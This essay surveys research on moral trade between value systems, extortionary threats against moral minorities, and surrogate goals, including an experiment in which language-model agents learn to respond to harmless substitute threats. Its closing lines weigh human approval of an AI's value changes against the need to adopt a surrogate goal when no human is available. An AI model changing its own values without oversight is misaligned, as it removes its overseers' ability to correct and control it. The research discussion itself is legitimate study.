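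Ord finds strikingly little moral trade today. Thousands of Americans used websites to offer vote swaps in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of doubts about election law. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that donors may overrate their own side's effectiveness or give to show their allegiance. We therefore have little experience of how moral trade would work on a large scale.

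### From one per cent to half

People who care intensely about one thing can get much of it by trading with people who don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a collector who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait. He might acquire most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have his money.

Suppose a hundred people each own one unit of nearby resources and one unit of distant resources. They all agree about what is right, but only one is motivated to do it. The other 99 want to use resources close to home, so they value a nearby unit at 100 and a distant one at 1. The motivated owner values both units equally because she can do as much good with either.

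She offers her nearby unit in exchange for all 99 distant units. Each seller gives up a distant unit worth 1 and receives a ninety-ninth of a nearby unit, worth about 1.01, so every seller gains slightly. She now owns 100 of the 200 units, which raises her share from 1% to 50%.

If the sellers compete, they will bid the price of her nearby unit up to 99 distant units, and she won't have to bargain hard. But they could do better by negotiating together. If they gave her only 49, she would end up with a quarter of all resources.

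Her gains depend on how differently the others value the two kinds of resource and on how rare people like her are. The table assumes that sellers compete.

| Motivated owners | How the others value a nearby and a distant unit | Motivated share before trade | Motivated share after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 and 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 and 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 and 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
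| 1 in a million | 100 and 1 | 0.0001% | 0.005% |

A motivated owner gains nothing by trading nearby resources for distant ones if the other owners value both equally, because she can get only one distant unit for each nearby one. Even if the others prefer nearby resources, none will give more than 100 distant units for a nearby one. At that rate, a single motivated owner among a million would become about fifty times richer but still control only a tiny share of the total.

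If value grows in proportion to resources, the owner who ends up with half can achieve half of all possible value. That is just enough for a mostly-great future, provided nobody does anything terrible with the other half. She could achieve more if more of the resources were distant. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave all the other reachable galaxies to utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. By Tomasik's figures, the Milky Way has at most one in 500 of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies it belongs to, so the majority could keep the whole Milky Way and still sell nearly everything.

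### Time, risk and goods that serve two aims

Some reasons for trade may fade as technology improves. Investors, for example, often trade because they make different predictions, and good AI advice could make their predictions more alike. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people will still want different places and kinds of resources, and will still differ in patience and attitudes to risk.

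An impatient person might value a unit today 5% more than a unit next year, and apply the same discount to each later year. He would then give up as many as 131 units due in a century for one unit now. A patient altruist with something to sell could therefore gain a large claim on the future at once, whereas the saving process that Christiano describes could take a century or more.

Differences over risk can have a similar effect. Even with very advanced technology, people may not be able to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a claim to such a galaxy has a 10% chance of yielding 100 units and otherwise yields nothing. A cautious owner whose satisfaction is the square root of what he has, and who owns nothing else, would exchange the claim for one certain unit. Someone who cares only about the average result would value it at ten. For this reason, Forethought's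 *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people whose wants have diminishing returns will sell most of their resources to people with linear preferences.

Two groups can also use the same resources to serve both their aims. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. They also think that a minority who care about digital minds could pay people who are indifferent to treat those minds better, if better treatment is cheap.

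Suppose that one motivated owner holds 1 of 100 units of resources, and indifferent owners use the other 99 to run digital workers whose lives are neither good nor bad. If making the workers happy would reduce output by 0.5%, she could compensate the other owners with about half of her unit. If happy workers achieve a tenth of the value of the best use of the same resources, the total value rises from 1% of the maximum to about 10%. This is an excellent trade for her, but the result is still far from a mostly-great future.

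Similar views do not always combine well. Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Annie could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than with Bob.

### When everyone wants more of everything

Trade achieves much less when both sides have linear preferences and care equally about all resources. Suppose two people each own a galaxy, and one wants as much bliss as possible while the other wants as much freedom as possible. Without a deal, each gets the full value of her own galaxy and nothing from the other's. The best conceivable deal would give each the full value of both galaxies, so trade can at most double what each gets.

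In practice, they would gain less. If they created societies that were 90% as good as possible by both standards, each would get 1.8 times as much as before. At 50%, neither would gain anything. A hundred owners could each gain a hundredfold only if one good were nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and Forethought doubts such a good would usually exist. A joint fund avoids this problem because the contributors already share an aim.

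The limit of two applies to parties with equal resources. Someone with one unit could gain much more by trading with someone who has 99, but she can offer only one unit in return. If making the digital workers happy reduced output by 2% instead of 0.5%, the others would lose almost two units and she could not fully compensate them.

Motivated people may also have to compete with selfish buyers who have linear preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with such preferences as among people in general. In the first example, that would give the motivated owner nine selfish rivals. The ten buyers would trade their ten nearby units for the 90 sellers' distant units, so each buyer would get nine. She would end up with 5% of all resources instead of 50%. If all the other owners had linear preferences, nobody would sell, and she would stay at 1%.

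### Bans, bad timing and concentrated power

A minority can trade only if the majority can't just take what the minority owns. Tomasik argues that each side's share of a compromise depends roughly on its chance of winning a fight. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. If each side has an even chance of total victory, worth 100, it can expect 50 from fighting. A compromise that removes mainly the animals the ecologists value least might give each side 60. But a minority with almost no chance of winning has a much weaker claim. Some people might also prefer to fight. If twice the resources were worth four times as much to someone, she would choose an even chance of getting everything over a guaranteed half.

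A majority might also ban the thing that a minority most wants to create. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which most people don't value but a minority values highly. People who agreed about morality would know that such a ban was wrong, but they might still vote for it out of distaste or to show loyalty to their group. Trade can sometimes overcome such a ban. Ord notes that an independent senator who holds the balance of power can support the government's bills in return for the policy she cares about most. A minority that didn't hold the balance of power would have less to offer.

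A motivated minority may get better terms by making deals early. Many people could now satisfy their strongest wants at little expense and might sell a claim to a distant galaxy for a comfortable life. The Forethought essay points out that once they are rich, they may have only linear wants left. Early deals would also be easier to check. Tomasik calculates that a message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster would take 55 million years to reach its centre, and suggests dividing up space before anyone sends the first probes.

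If power is concentrated, there may be no motivated person with anything to trade. Suppose one person in a hundred is motivated. A thousand people chosen at random would almost certainly include a motivated person, but a group of ten would have only about a 10% chance of including one. If one person in a million is motivated, even a group of a thousand would have only a 0.1% chance. These figures are probably too optimistic, because people who seize power are not a random sample.

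### Threats against what the minority cares about

Victoria's concern for animals lets her gain from trade, but it also lets other people extort resources from her. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

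Moral agreement would not remove this danger. If Alice knew what was bad and didn't care, she would know what to threaten. Bob might be too scrupulous to threaten her in return. People with the correct moral view could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Some threats might be carried out. Alice gains nothing from mistreating the animals once Bob has refused, so her threat is believable only if she has bound herself to do it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) describes how two AI systems could make conflicting commitments of this kind. Each might bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either could see that the other had done the same.

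The harm from threats depends heavily on how much bad outcomes count against good ones. In a footnote, the Forethought essay considers a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If bads and goods count equally, a future that would have scored 100 scores 98, because it has one unit less of good and one unit of bad. If bads count 100 times as much, it scores −1, which is worse than extinction. Threats that used 1% of all resources, taken from the other owners' half, would cancel the 50 points that the motivated owner achieved through trade if bads counted only 50 times as much as goods.

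Bad things may count for more than good things because suffering matters more than happiness, or because the value of good things levels off while the harm from bad ones keeps growing. Suffering might also take fewer resources to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill assess whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future on several moral views.

| What the correct view says | If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats | If nobody carries out threats |
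|---|---|---|
| Value levels off, and goods can offset bads fairly easily | Likely | Likely |
| Value levels off, and only much larger goods can offset bads | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value levels off, and goods cannot offset bads | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
| Value grows with resources, and bads count about as much as goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines well with others | Trade probably not enough |
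| Value grows with resources, and bads count much more | Unlikely | Trade probably not enough |

They admit they have not studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because learning about threats could make people more likely to use them.

### How people might defend themselves

Most legal systems punish blackmail, but lawmakers would find it hard to ban every harmful threat while allowing ordinary bargaining. Someone who wants to threaten to build a cruel farm unless he is paid could instead offer to cancel a cruel farm he says he was already planning, and the person asked to pay may be unable to tell whether the plan was genuine. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

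Bob could commit to never giving in to threats. If Alice believed him, she would have no reason to threaten him. But Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, warns that people who profit from threats might punish someone who makes such a commitment, to discourage others from doing the same. They would punish Bob by harming the things he cares about.

Baumann suggests giving an AI agent an additional, harmless thing to care about, which he calls a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. For example, Bob's agent might care as much about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about preventing cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere. If Bob's agent refused and she carried out the threat, no animal would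 suffer.

A surrogate goal protects the animals but not Bob's money, because the agent might still pay Alice. It therefore helps most if bads count much more than goods. For it to work, Alice must believe that the agent really cares about the sphere, and she must find the new threat about as attractive as the old one. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most situations, at least one side will lack some of the information needed to compare threats.

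In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could respond to harmless threats as they do to harmful ones. In one example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business, and the harmless substitute is a threat to burn $100. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute equally expensive to carry out.

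Just explaining the rule to a model worked much less well than training it or dividing the task into three steps. The three-step method uses a separate conversation for each step. The model detects a substitute threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and then decides how to respond without seeing that the original threat was harmless. Training and the three-step method matched the models' usual responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects on other tasks. The experiment tested how the threatened agent responds, but not whether a real threatener would believe the agent and change targets.

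Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines how AI systems could reduce the damage from failed bargaining by basing their decisions on each other's inner workings. But if failed negotiations do less damage, each side may be tempted to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. A developer who forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval could accidentally prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available.
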